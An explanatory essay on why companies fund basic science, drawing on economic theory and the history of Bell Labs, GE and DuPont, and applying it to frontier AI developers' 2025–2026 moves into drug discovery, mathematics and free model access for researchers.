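# Why AI companies fund scientific research and outside partnerships, and what this does to science

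## Why would a company pay for basic science at all?

Corporate basic research is scientific work that a company pays for to gain knowledge, with no particular product in view. American companies, including General Electric, DuPont, IBM and the Bell telephone system, have done such work since the early twentieth century, and some of their employees have won Nobel prizes for it. The newest companies to join them are frontier AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Between them, these AI companies now run biology laboratories, buy drug-discovery firms, make grants to universities and give scientists free use of their models.

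Economists have long found it odd that companies pay for basic science. Scientific findings are hard to keep private, so other people usually get most of the benefit. The standard theory therefore predicts that companies will leave basic science largely to governments and universities, and from the 1980s onwards many large American companies did roughly that. Others kept paying, and their reasons are a natural starting point for understanding why AI companies fund science.

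### The argument that companies will spend too little

Applied research aims at a known practical problem, and development turns existing knowledge into something a company can sell. In theory basic research comes before both, but in practice the three overlap. In *The Link Between Science and Invention*, Nelson (1962) examined the basic research behind the transistor at Bell Labs, the telephone company's laboratory. The case challenged the common assumption that basic scientists give little thought to uses. Many of them start from a practical puzzle, such as why a device works or how the body responds to a drug, as Nelson (2006) later stressed in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*. Company science has nearly always been of this sort. Even in the most university-like corporate laboratories, researchers worked on problems that mattered to the business, according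 to *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019).

A spillover is the part of a discovery's value that goes to people who did not pay for it. Knowledge spills over easily because one person can use it without leaving less for others. In 1813, Thomas Jefferson compared it to a candle that lights another and loses nothing. The National Academies' *The Role of Scientific and Technical Data and Information* (2003) uses the same image to explain that an idea's value to society is the sum of what everyone gains from it, which is far more than any single buyer gains. In business, the beneficiaries are often other firms, which "free-ride" on the discovery, as the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) puts it. Appropriability is the share of a discovery's total value that the organisation that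 paid for it can capture.

Richard Nelson argued in a 1959 article, *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, that a company weighs the cost of a project against only its own share of the benefit. It will therefore turn down projects that are well worth doing for society. Basic research suffers most because it is the hardest to predict where its uses will turn up.

Take an invented project, purely as an illustration. It costs $10 million and is worth $100 million to society. A company that can capture 5% of that value gets $5 million back, and declines. A company that already sells a product which the finding would improve might capture 15%, or $15 million, and accepts. The science is the same in both cases. In general a company goes ahead only if

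appropriability × value to society > cost,

which here means a share above 10%. Delay raises the hurdle. If the $100 million arrives only after 13 years, and the company discounts the future at 8% a year, the benefit is worth about $37 million today. The company now needs a 27% share, and the one with 15% declines as well.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, extended the argument by explaining why markets handle knowledge badly. Research is risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the researcher's incentive to succeed. The only private remedy Arrow saw was a large corporation with many small projects, which in effect insures itself. Knowledge is also hard to sell, because a buyer cannot judge its worth before seeing it and has no need to pay afterward. And because use does not wear information out, society does best when everyone can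 have it for the cost of passing it on, but at that price nobody earns anything by producing it.

Arrow gave the example of a metal found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. Anyone who uses the metal for that purpose uses the finding. So does a rival who decides to test chemically related materials, and so do the people who profit from what the rival discovers. No workable patent law could make them all pay for it. Basic research is used mainly in further research, so its benefits spread in the same way. A company could try to keep its results secret, but that would slow everyone's research. Arrow concluded that governments, or other organizations not run for profit, would have to pay for much of basic research.

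Some people reject that conclusion outright. Terence Kealey argued in a 1996 book that science would do better without government support; the review in Issues in Science and Technology's *A Science Funding Contrarian* credits Kealey with wide reading in the history of science, "if selectively". Nelson came to have a different reservation. To describe universities as a response to "market failure" is to explain one institution by the defects of another, and it leaves out how scientific communities actually work. There is a similar gap on the company side. The theory predicts a shortfall overall and leaves open which companies will be the exceptions, and the exceptions add up. American businesses put nearly $90 billion into basic and applied research in 2020, close to half of all research spending in the country, by the figures in Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Scientific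 Research in Corporate America*. (Much of that is applied work, where the argument bites less hard.)

### Why some companies pay anyway

According to AcaWiki's summary of Nathan Rosenberg's 1990 article *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, Rosenberg saw basic research as a very long-term investment, which suits established companies that can plan far ahead. But Rosenberg also noticed that companies often did basic research without planning to, when they set out to solve an applied problem and stumbled on something fundamental.

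Irving Langmuir's work at General Electric, described by Arora and colleagues, is a good example of how basic research can benefit a company. GE's light bulbs blackened with use, and its engineers had run out of things to try. Langmuir, a chemist with a doctorate from Göttingen, traced the blackening to tungsten evaporating from the hot filament. This meant that filling the bulb with inert gas would help, while the obvious remedy, a better vacuum, would not. GE got a longer-lasting lamp, and Langmuir's discoveries in surface chemistry led to a Nobel prize in 1932. A company can't plan such lucky results, but it can be in a position to use them. Nelson pointed out in 1959 that a firm with a broad range of technologies is likely to find some use for a result, whatever direction the research takes.

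A company that makes a discovery also gets a head start. It can have a product on sale before its rivals understand the science, and that lead may be worth more than a patent. Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American companies in 1986 and estimated that, without patents, they would still have developed all but about 14% of their inventions. They evidently had other ways to make money from the rest. But Mansfield asked about inventions, and a head start on a basic finding is usually longer and vaguer than one on a product.

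Rosenberg also described basic research as "a ticket of admission to an information network". Only people who can follow outside science can use it, and the surest way to follow a field is to work in it. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave the name "absorptive capacity" to an organisation's ability to recognise and use outside knowledge, which it builds partly by doing research itself. Their theoretical model reversed part of the older argument. If a company needs its own research to learn from other people's, then more outside knowledge can be a reason to spend more on research.

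A company may need its own researchers to make use of technology it buys from others. Arora and colleagues recount that DuPont tried repeatedly in the 1910s to make viscose rayon from British patents and failed, because nobody there understood them well enough. It had to bring in other companies with the know-how as partners. AT&T had a similar problem with the Audion, an early vacuum tube that could detect radio signals. It bought the rights in 1913, found that the device behaved erratically, and needed a physicist and a team of 25 researchers for two years to make it dependable. By 1915 the improved tubes were amplifying calls between New York and San Francisco. These are anecdotes, but they show clearly how in-house research can make a company a more competent buyer. A company that does research for this reason may need rather little of it.

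Another reason is that many scientists will accept lower pay in return for being able to publish and choose their own problems. Scott Stern tested this in a 2004 study of biologists who had just finished their doctorates and had several job offers. He compared the offers each person received, because the best candidates tend to get both more freedom and more pay, which could hide the trade-off in a comparison between people. Jobs that promised some freedom of research, or encouraged publication, paid substantially less. In the invented example, if lower salaries reduce the project's cost from $10 million to $8 million, the company needs to capture only 8% of the value.

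Managers have usually seen publication as the downside of this bargain, because rivals can learn from the papers and other employers can see who wrote them. In *Bread Upon the Waters*, Shvadron (2025) tested whether companies also benefit when outside scientists build on their papers, at their own expense, and produce knowledge the companies can use. Among papers published by listed American companies from 1990 to 2012, only 7% were cited directly in the company's own patents. Another 33% were linked to those patents indirectly, through outside research that had built on the original paper.

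A promising finding will attract both academics and more company money, so a chain of citations does not prove that the outside work caused anything. To isolate the effect of outside attention, Shvadron used the fame of the other authors in the same journal issue, measured by the H-index, a score based on how often others cite a scientist's papers. Journals group papers into issues more or less by chance. In the days of print, more people picked up issues that included a famous author, so the neighbouring papers collected extra citations for reasons unrelated to their quality. Shvadron found that more outside follow-on research led companies to invest more in science afterwards and to patent more successfully. It also made their researchers more likely to stay, though managers had feared the opposite. The gains were larger in young fields and where the company held related patents and had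 its own research capability.

The value of all this is harder to estimate. Shvadron's leading example is the 1986 discovery by two IBM researchers, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, of a material that carries electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. IBM cited their paper in 16 patents with an estimated private value of $146 million, and cited the outside research that followed in 563 more, with an estimated value of $1.9 billion. IBM would surely have made some of those later inventions anyway, so the larger figure is an upper limit on what the outside research was worth to it. However, Andrew Odlyzko, a former Bell Labs researcher quoted by Arora and colleagues, observed that groups in Houston and Alabama and at Bell Labs made important further discoveries within weeks, so IBM would have had to share the profits of any commercial success. Publication brought IBM a great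 deal of free research, but it also ended any hope of having the field to itself.

The statistical result depends on printed journals, so the effect may not be the same size in machine learning today, where researchers find papers online. The returns are also slow. In an earlier version of the work, included in *Essays on Corporate Science and Firms’ Interactions with Academia* (Shvadron, 2024), patents cited the third generation of follow-on papers an average of 13 years after the original publication (the invented example uses this figure).

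In the same dissertation, Shvadron tested more directly whether companies' research depends on their ability to profit from it. He studied findings that companies had both patented and published, where someone else's earlier invention later came to light and weakened the patent. Companies then did less research that built on the affected finding than on comparable ones. The drop was sharpest where there was little trade in patents and licences, so a company could not easily rely on another firm to bring a product to market. The sample came from only 81 companies, and large firms in active technology markets did more follow-on research instead. A second test, which used only patents and covered 766 companies, found a smaller effect in the expected direction, with companies later citing their own weakened patents about 5% less.

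### How the corporate laboratory rose and shrank

In the nineteenth century, American companies mostly bought their inventions. The head of Bell's patent department wrote in 1885 that it "never will pay commercially, to keep an establishment of professional inventors". By the 1920s, several of the largest companies, including Bell's parent AT&T, had changed their minds.

To explain the change, Arora and colleagues studied 466 companies that patented between 1926 and 1940. They measured each company's commitment to science by its journal articles, its laboratories and the prominent scientists it employed. Two thirds of the companies ran a laboratory and 43% published, but the top 8% of publishing companies produced three quarters of the papers. Companies whose patents cited scientific articles, a sign that they worked at the edge of what was known, published nearly 38 times as much as the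 others. The companies that invested in science were large, led concentrated markets, and depended on fields in which American universities trailed Europe's. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are correlations and that they had no natural experiment to test them.

The lamp industry illustrates the pattern. GE had nearly 90% of American lamp sales in 1900, so it would profit from almost any improvement in bulbs. Westinghouse had 13% of the market and, after an antitrust settlement in 1911, a right to GE's lamp patents and technical information. It had little reason to do the science itself, and for a long time it did not. Neither company could turn to the universities instead, because universities spent much less on research than the largest companies did. In 1930, AT&T's research budget was $23.2 million and DuPont's was $5.5 million. Even DuPont's budget was more than the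 Universities of Chicago and California, the two biggest academic spenders, had spent combined a year or so earlier.

AT&T went furthest. For most of the twentieth century it was the regulated monopoly supplier of telephone service to most of the United States. Its Bell Labs employed 15,000 people at their peak in the late 1960s, about 1,200 of them with doctorates, and fourteen alumni have won Nobel prizes. Arrow had shown that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because it already earns the old profits and only adds to them. But he allowed that a monopolist might be an exception if it could capture more of the benefit, and Bell Labs looks like such a case. Claude Shannon's theory of information, a mathematical account of how much a channel can carry, was about as abstract as company research gets, but AT&T owned the network and stood to gain more than anyone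 from making it more efficient.

AT&T's monopoly also paid for a broad range of expertise. Physicists at Purdue University and General Electric had tried to build electronic devices from solid materials in the 1940s. Arora and colleagues argue that Bell Labs got the transistor because only it had physicists, chemists and metallurgists on one team, along with wartime experience in purifying semiconductors. The public benefited greatly from the invention. Antitrust pressure, including a settlement in 1956, kept AT&T out of many of the markets that the transistor opened and pushed it to license the technology freely, and younger firms such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild built an industry on it. AT&T can have captured only a small share of the transistor's total value, but that value was so large that even a small share may have covered the cost of the research.

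The laboratories shrank from the 1980s onward. The share of American business R&D that was research rather than development fell from about 30% in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015. In a 2019 study by Arora and colleagues, the average research-performing company outside the life sciences published about 20 scientific papers a year in the 1980s and about 10 in the 2000s, while its patents rose from around 10 a year to more than 70. AT&T spun Bell Labs off into Lucent in 1996. In the 1960s, DuPont's central laboratory had published more in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined. DuPont closed it in 2016 under pressure from an activist investor.

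Several things had changed at once. Rivals had become quicker at using each other's science: their patents cited a company's papers far more often in 2015 than in 1980. Investors pressed companies to stick to one line of business, which left fewer places for a surprising result to land. Laxer antitrust enforcement let large companies buy inventive small ones, and universities, which had grown enormously on federal money since the Second World War, now offered much of the knowledge that companies had once had to make for themselves. The mood had changed too. When two IBM scientists won the 1986 Nobel prize for a microscope that can image single atoms, IBM played down the discovery to investors, for fear that its share price would fall. (The source for this is IBM's own former research director.)

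Science remained as useful as before in these years. Patents kept citing it, and if anything they cited newer work. But the stock market's valuation of a company's scientific capability fell, because the company's share of the value was shrinking even though the value to society held up. Drug companies, which had strong patents and a regulator to convince, were the main exception, and they published more as others published less. More recently, the decline in corporate publishing has partly reversed. Shvadron reports marked growth in corporate papers on AI, robotics and quantum computing, in data that run to 2021.

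### When corporate basic research has lasted

No experiment has shown which features keep a company laboratory alive, and the famous cases are few. But the long-lived laboratories shared most of the following features, and each suggests a question to ask about an AI company.

- A product that the research improves, with large sales. Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory created the first personal computer with a graphical interface in the 1970s, and Apple and Microsoft got much of the benefit. Xerox did profit handsomely from the laser printer, which sat close to its copier business. Does a scientific result feed into a model or service that the AI company already sells?
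- Distance from rivals. Companies stay in research when they can use the results in their own inventions and keep them from direct competitors, Arora and colleagues conclude. Frontier AI developers compete closely with one another, so on this point history offers them the least comfort. How soon could a competitor use the same finding?
- Breadth. A general-purpose model might count as the kind of broad technological base that Nelson had in mind, since chemists and drug makers can use it as well as programmers. Can the company actually earn money in those fields when a result turns up there?
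- Assets that others lack. Google trained image-recognition systems on a private set of 300 million pictures when the best-known university collection held about one million, and it could afford to publish its methods because few others could exploit them as fully. What does the company own that makes an open finding worth more to it than to anyone else?
- A gap in public science. GE and AT&T did their own physics because American universities could not do it for them. Could the company get the same knowledge more cheaply from a university or a start-up?
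- Patience, with some connection to the business. Odlyzko credited Bell Labs' success to a loose link with the market, close enough to keep researchers on real problems and slack enough for them to spend years on one. Who can cut the research budget after a bad year, and how quickly?

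## What do AI companies gain from scientific discovery?

A frontier AI developer could have at least six reasons to pay for science. It may sincerely want to cure disease and extend knowledge. It may be looking for its next market, now that programming is an established one. It may also need hard problems with checkable answers to train and test its models. Discoveries can also help convince customers and investors that the models work, attract scientists as employees, and earn goodwill from governments and the public.

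No one can observe a motive, and a company may hold all six at once. What outsiders can do is compare the reasons companies give with what they buy, build and announce, and whom they hire. The best source of stated reasons is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public, because investors can sue a company over misleading statements in such a document. (Hopes for the future are much safer ground than statements of fact, and the prospectus has plenty of both.)

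### A mission to cure disease

The best-known statement of the mission is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Fortune (2026) quotes its central forecast, that AI will let biologists make the progress of the next 50 to 100 years in five to ten, which Amodei called a "compressed 21st century". The essay is useful as evidence of motive mainly because he wrote it before Anthropic had a product specifically for biologists. The company launched its first life-science product on 20 October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic takes aim at biotech with Claude for Life Sciences* (2025).

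Anthropic's prospectus expresses the same hope. It opens with a letter from the founders naming four areas where AI could most improve lives, with biology and medicine first, according to Huxiu's *全球最大规模IPO、10大药企9家买单，Anthropic刚刚上市* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site. Turner's *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (2026) reproduces the main passages, in which Anthropic tells investors that AI could cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease, among others. Anthropic also warns them that pursuing AI's wider benefits can conflict with "the natural incentives of a for-profit company".

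Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It does not mention science or medicine. Anthropic calls faster scientific progress "a core part" of its public benefit mission, but this is its own interpretation of a broad purpose, and later management could interpret it differently.

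OpenAI also links scientific discovery to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. OpenAI's *Our new blog for science* describes faster discovery as one of the most effective ways to do that. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, long summed up its plan as solving intelligence first and then using it to solve everything else.

The best evidence in companies' conduct that the mission matters to them is Anthropic's choice of diseases. According to The Decoder, Anthropic announced in mid-2026 that it would run its own drug programmes for conditions that the industry considers unprofitable. The first ones include rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. A company looking only for revenue would be unlikely to start with these diseases. But Anthropic also said in the announcement that first-hand experience would help it build better models and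 tools for the rest of the industry. It has not disclosed what the programmes cost, so outsiders cannot judge how much it is giving up for them.

DeepMind has the longest record in scientific discovery. Its work on AlphaFold2, a 2020 system that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned a Nobel prize in 2024. Here too, the scientific mission has gained a commercial side. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, raised $600 million from investors (Fortune, 2026).

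### A market after coding

In *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？*, Liu (2026) cites someone at XtalPi, a Chinese company that uses AI to design drugs, who said AI developers are rushing into pharmaceuticals because they need another large professional market after programming, their first. Jandali, who heads the commercial side of Anthropic's life-science work, also made the comparison with coding, telling MedCity News that AI in software went from completing lines of code to working with growing independence. Anthropic is betting that AI in laboratories will follow the same path.

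In its prospectus, Anthropic puts worldwide spending on medicines at more than $2 trillion in 2026, a figure quoted in pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026). This total is a poor guide to what drug makers might pay for software, and Anthropic does not report life-science revenue separately or forecast it.

Anthropic does disclose that nine of the ten largest pharmaceutical companies each paid it at least $100,000 in the year to 30 September 2026. That guarantees only $900,000 in total, while Anthropic's revenue from all customers passed $33 billion in nine months. The true figure for the drug companies must be far higher. Huxiu reports that more than 50,000 people at Eli Lilly actively use Claude, Anthropic's model, and that about 60,000 at Sanofi use an assistant built on it every day. But much of that use has nothing to do with discovery. Lilly's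 lawyers and accountants use Claude, as do its scientists, and Sanofi's assistant covers personnel and engineering. The customer list therefore doesn't show that drug companies buy AI for science.

Selling models to researchers also eases the problem of appropriability, the difficulty of capturing the value of a discovery. A drug company gets nothing from a failed experiment and must share the gains from a successful one. Anthropic receives its fee before anyone knows the result. The fee is only a small share of what a discovery is worth, but Anthropic can collect fees from thousands of projects that other people fund.

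The companies' conduct fits this motive closely. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) describes a model for biology and drug discovery that OpenAI launched in April 2026 and named after the chemist Rosalind Franklin. In the same month Anthropic gave a board seat to Vas Narasimhan, then chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. Anthropic held an invitation-only event to introduce Claude Science, a workbench that brings scientists' databases and software together. The guest list in Anthropic's *The Briefing* begins with senior executives from drug and medical-device companies, followed by academic laboratory heads. On 20 October 2026 OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, whose software is useful but far from basic research. It tracks experiments and works out how a manufacturing delay will affect a clinical trial.

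### Hard problems with checkable answers

Developers train models partly by letting them attempt a problem many times, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the model to favor what scored well. The method depends on reliable scores. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof quickly and cheaply, while testing a biological prediction may take weeks of physical experiments on chemicals and cells in a wet lab. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas "where verification is relatively fast".

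The post also gives a good example of using science to test models. Anthropic asked two models, Opus 4.8 and the more capable Mythos Preview, to design small proteins that would stick to particular target proteins, an early step in making some drugs. The models worked for a day or two at a time with no scientific guidance after the first instructions. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and measured the proteins. Depending on the set-up, 22% to 35% of the designs stuck, compared with 10% to 15% in typical projects. The models succeeded with 14 of the 15 targets.

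The odd results may have been more useful to Anthropic than the averages. Opus 4.8 succeeded with TNFα, a difficult target that some of the best-known inflammation drugs act on, while the stronger model failed. Anthropic says it does not know why. None of the 90 designs for a large bacterial protein was a confirmed success. Claude showed a different kind of weakness in a second experiment, on reading the output of laboratory instruments. It first reported that four signals had disappeared, then checked its work and found that only two had. Textbook questions are a poor way to find such faults, because a model may have seen the answers in training.

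OpenAI also builds scientific tests. In November 2026 it introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks in interpreting raw experimental data and handling everyday laboratory science. It had already released GeneBench-Pro, which it uses to test models on complex real-world genomics data.

It is harder to tell how far scientific work feeds back into training. *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the best way to find the bottlenecks is to "get deeply involved in real drug programs". The company worked with six drug developers in 2026 and reports in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) that it learned a lot about how Claude needs to improve. Those lessons could reach the next model in many ways, but Anthropic rules some of them out. Under its programme for vetted biology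 institutions, it keeps records of their use of Claude for 30 days and does not train on them. To get experimental data, it therefore has to produce them or make an arrangement with someone who has them. XtalPi's representative told Liu that the AI companies' two main weaknesses in drug research are a shortage of high-quality private data and a lack of laboratories.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with everything else secondary. On that reading, a scientific problem is valuable mostly for what the model learns from it. This explains the work on mathematics well, but it explains the work on muscular dystrophy less well, because each answer there is slow and expensive to get. The work on muscular dystrophy makes more sense if the company also wants to sell to biologists or cure diseases.

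### Showing what the models can do

Kenneth Arrow observed that a buyer cannot judge knowledge before seeing it, and the same applies to AI models. A drug company cannot easily tell from a test score whether a model will help its chemists, but a public discovery lets it examine an example of the model's work before paying.

When Weil (2025), then an OpenAI executive, announced a group called OpenAI for Science in September 2025, he said that it wanted to "prove that AI models are ready to accelerate fundamental science". He was looking for academics who were among the best in their fields, thoroughly convinced about AI, and "great science communicators". The last requirement suggests that the group was meant to publicize research as well as do it. Anthropic also uses discoveries to promote its models, telling investors in its prospectus that Claude has found a molecular machine that might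 become a gene-editing tool.

Usage figures serve the same purpose. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports that about 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT mainly for advanced science and mathematics, sending 8.4 million messages, an average of between six and seven each. These users include students and engineers, so the count is a better guide to demand than to how much research is being done.

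A demonstration is more convincing when someone else checks it, which is one reason to pay Adaptyv and Twist to measure the proteins. Anthropic is also fairly candid about its models' faults. Its science blog says the models can invent results, flatter the user and get stuck on problems an expert would find trivial. However, a company chooses which projects to write up, so readers learn about the failures within a successful project but may never hear of a project that failed altogether.

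### Attracting scientists

In April 2026 Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a young company applying AI to biology, for just over $400 million in stock. *Anthropic's $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the company had fewer than ten people, most of whom had been computational biologists at the drug company Genentech. Anthropic therefore paid more than $40 million per person. Some of the price may have been for technology, but the deal seems to have been largely a way to recruit the staff.

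Scott Stern found that young biologists gave up pay in exchange for freedom and the chance to publish. Coefficient's people, by contrast, received a great deal of money, so this case gives no sign that a science programme saves Anthropic money on salaries.

Scientific work might still help AI companies attract people who would not come for money alone. Jonah Cool, a cell biologist who leads Anthropic's life-science partnerships, told Fortune that Amodei's essay had inspired him, but one person's account is weak evidence. It matters more to the company whether work on disease attracts machine-learning researchers, who could earn a great deal at any of its rivals, and there is no good evidence either way.

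### Goodwill from governments and the public

OpenAI cited a survey when it introduced a set of early scientific results from its GPT-5 model. Sixty per cent of Americans said that scientific and medical breakthroughs reach them too slowly, 73% wanted better ways to speed up discovery, and 69% called scientific leadership a top national priority. OpenAI's policy staff reused the last two figures in *Speeding Up Science (with link)* as evidence that most Americans regard AI in science and medicine as common sense. But neither figure measures attitudes to AI, and people who want faster cures may not think any better of a company that promises them.

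The same post makes a better argument, that the results of science are "visible, testable, and shared". Much of what AI companies sell is invisible to people who do not buy it, whereas a new treatment is easy to point to. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* adapts the argument for governments. It presents frontier AI as a way to keep American science ahead, and addresses the national laboratories and universities that OpenAI hopes to work with.

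Goodwill is worth money to AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights the Pentagon and Amodei's personal reputation among the risks that Anthropic lists for investors. A company that tells the public its technology could be catastrophic also needs benefits to point to, such as scientific discoveries.

### Is the science marketing for a share offering?

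Sceptics put the last few motives together. In Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026), published while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares, the health-technology dealmaker Lloyd Price calls the move into medicine "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play". (Price also sees it as a way to find new revenue, so this is a milder view than the headline.)

Sceptics can point to the timing of the companies' science announcements. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it intended to go public, and on 30 June it released *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (2026). It filed its prospectus on 26 October. The next day it published its drug-development results and disclosed that it had bought Mithril Medicine, a company with one full-time employee and two possible treatments for muscular dystrophy. Huxiu dates that purchase to July, which would mean Anthropic had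 held the news for about three months. OpenAI released three results in mathematics, computer science and physics the day Anthropic filed. On 15 and 16 November, just before Anthropic's shares began trading on the 19th, OpenAI opened its science blog and offered 200,000 researchers free access.

Some of this is coincidence. OpenAI published at least six research posts between 26 October and 6 November, so it was quite likely to publish something near any date a rival chose. Anthropic's scientific work also began well before the offering. Amodei's essay came out in 2024, the first biology product followed in 2025, and Anthropic bought Coefficient before announcing that it would go public. The muscular dystrophy programmes cannot reach human trials before the end of 2028, far too late to help sell shares in 2026. Anthropic also gave investors no life-science revenue forecast, which would have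 been the most direct way to use the science to raise its share price.

This evidence doesn't rule out investors as an audience. Anthropic was raising money privately long before it went public, and a forecast may be missing because the figure would have been small. OpenAI also started its science group at a convenient time. The Decoder pointed out that critics were then calling GPT-5 a disappointment and questioning the company's spending.

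Most likely, the offering influenced when and how prominently Anthropic announced its work, but was not the reason for the work. Sceptics also assume that impressing investors and building a business are separate activities, but here they overlap. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* describes curing disease as the company's plan for growth. An investor who believes that is backing a real strategy, though it may fail. The prospectus warns that the life-science work could run into laboratory accidents, regulatory trouble and failed research.

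### Which predictions have held so far?

Each motive should have a different effect on which fields a company chooses, what it shares or keeps secret, and how it reacts when money is short.

| Motive | Fields to expect | What the company would publish | After a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Large unmet needs, including unprofitable ones | Results, tools and failures | Keeps going at a loss |
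| New market | Fields with rich customers, drugs above all | Demonstrations, and tools that make its product more useful | Keeps whatever sells |
| Checkable problems | Mathematics and computing, then quick experiments | Scores, but few training methods | Keeps going, because its models depend on it |
| Proof of capability | Famous problems | Successes, quickly | Cuts back once buyers are convinced |
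| Recruitment | Whatever the wanted scientists care about | Papers with their names on | Cuts back along with hiring |
| Goodwill | Common diseases and national priorities | Successes, in plain language | Keeps the cheap and visible parts |

No single motive accounts for the fields AI companies choose. Selling to drug companies explains most of the work in biology but not the work in mathematics, which has few paying customers. OpenAI's best-known results in the autumn of 2026 were in mathematics, beginning in September with a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries*, 2026). These problems are famous and their answers can be checked, so they suit a company that wants to train its models or show them off. The work on rare diseases fits the mission better than it fits the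 commercial motives.

Publishing research is weaker evidence than it seems that a company has motives beyond the market. Anthropic released the instructions, designs and laboratory data from its protein experiment, including the failures. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how Claude rewrote more than 30 free programs that biologists use to predict and design molecules, making them about four times faster on average. The company gave away all the improved code in September 2026. Scientists benefit from this, but Claude also does its protein work by running these programs. Making them faster and cheaper to run makes Claude more useful, so a company that cared only about the market might have done the same.

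The companies are much less open about the systems that produce the results. Anthropic did the September work with an internal research model that it had not released. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI shared them and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. This is unusually open about the findings, but OpenAI kept the system that produced them inside the company. Some abilities in biology could help someone make a weapon, so companies have a safety reason as well as a commercial one for holding them back.

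AI companies have not really had a bad year that would test their support for science. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 and it went from an operating profit to a loss, but in October it extended its programme of free access for scientists to 20 more foundations and research institutes. It could easily afford to, because most of the money it had raised was still unspent.

When a bad year comes, Anthropic's ownership may protect its science from the kind of investor pressure that closed DuPont's laboratory. Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. An outside shareholder would therefore find it very hard to force such a closure, though the founders could still choose one themselves. They will have many chances to reconsider funding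 drug research before they know whether it has worked, because results take so long. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads biology at Anthropic, told Tech Brew (2025) that the first wave of AI-designed drugs was only then entering early trials and that it was "too early to call it".

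## Why does biotechnology attract them most?

Biotechnology suits more of these motives than any other science. Patients need new drugs, drug companies can pay for help finding them, and a patent lets the owner of a successful drug keep an unusually large share of its value. Much of biology is also already in a form computers can read. Scientists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and DeepMind's AlphaFold showed that a model could predict the protein's shape from that string. The biggest attraction is probably that drug development is so slow, expensive and unreliable that even a modest improvement would be worth a great deal.

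### How a drug reaches patients

The process starts with a target, usually a protein in the body that seems to cause a disease or make it worse. Researchers look for a molecule that attaches to the target and changes what it does. The first one they find is rarely good enough to be a medicine, so they make hundreds or thousands of variants. They want one that binds tightly, lasts long enough in the body, does not affect other proteins and is practical to manufacture. They then test the best candidates in cells and animals, partly to see whether they are safe enough to give to people. If a regulator agrees that a candidate is safe enough, human trials can begin.

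Phase 1 trials usually involve a few dozen people and test safety and dosage. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take the drug, and the company gets its first real evidence of whether it works. Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and they are usually the most expensive part. Finally, the company sends the regulator its evidence, along with proof that it can make the drug to a consistent standard.

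Most drug candidates fail in clinical trials. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, tracked candidates from 2011 to 2020. About 52% of them got through phase 1, 29% of those got through phase 2, and 58% of those that reached phase 3 got through it. Regulators approved about 91% of the drugs that companies then submitted. Together, these rates mean that a candidate entering trials has about an 8% chance of reaching patients.

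OpenAI says developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, as Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*. Liu cites a 2026 study of 20 large drug companies by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that the average cost of taking a drug from discovery to launch rose from $2.23 billion in 2024 to $2.67 billion in 2025. Deloitte expected the companies' late-stage drugs to return 7% a year on the money invested, but only 2.9% without GLP-1 drugs, the class of weight-loss and diabetes medicines that includes Ozempic.

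An example with invented figures shows where the largest savings are. Suppose a drug candidate costs $50 million to design and test in animals. Trials then cost another $100 million if it fails, or $400 million if it succeeds, because a successful drug goes through every phase.

| | Candidates needed per approval | Total cost per approval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of candidates succeed | 10 | $1.8 billion |
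| 20% of candidates succeed | 5 | $1.05 billion |
| 10% succeed, but work before trials costs half as much | 10 | $1.55 billion |

Doubling the success rate halves the number of candidates needed but cuts the cost by 42% rather than half, because the one success still has to complete every trial. Halving the cost of the early work saves only 14%. An AI company could therefore help most by reducing the number of drugs that fail in trials, though this is also the hardest improvement to demonstrate.

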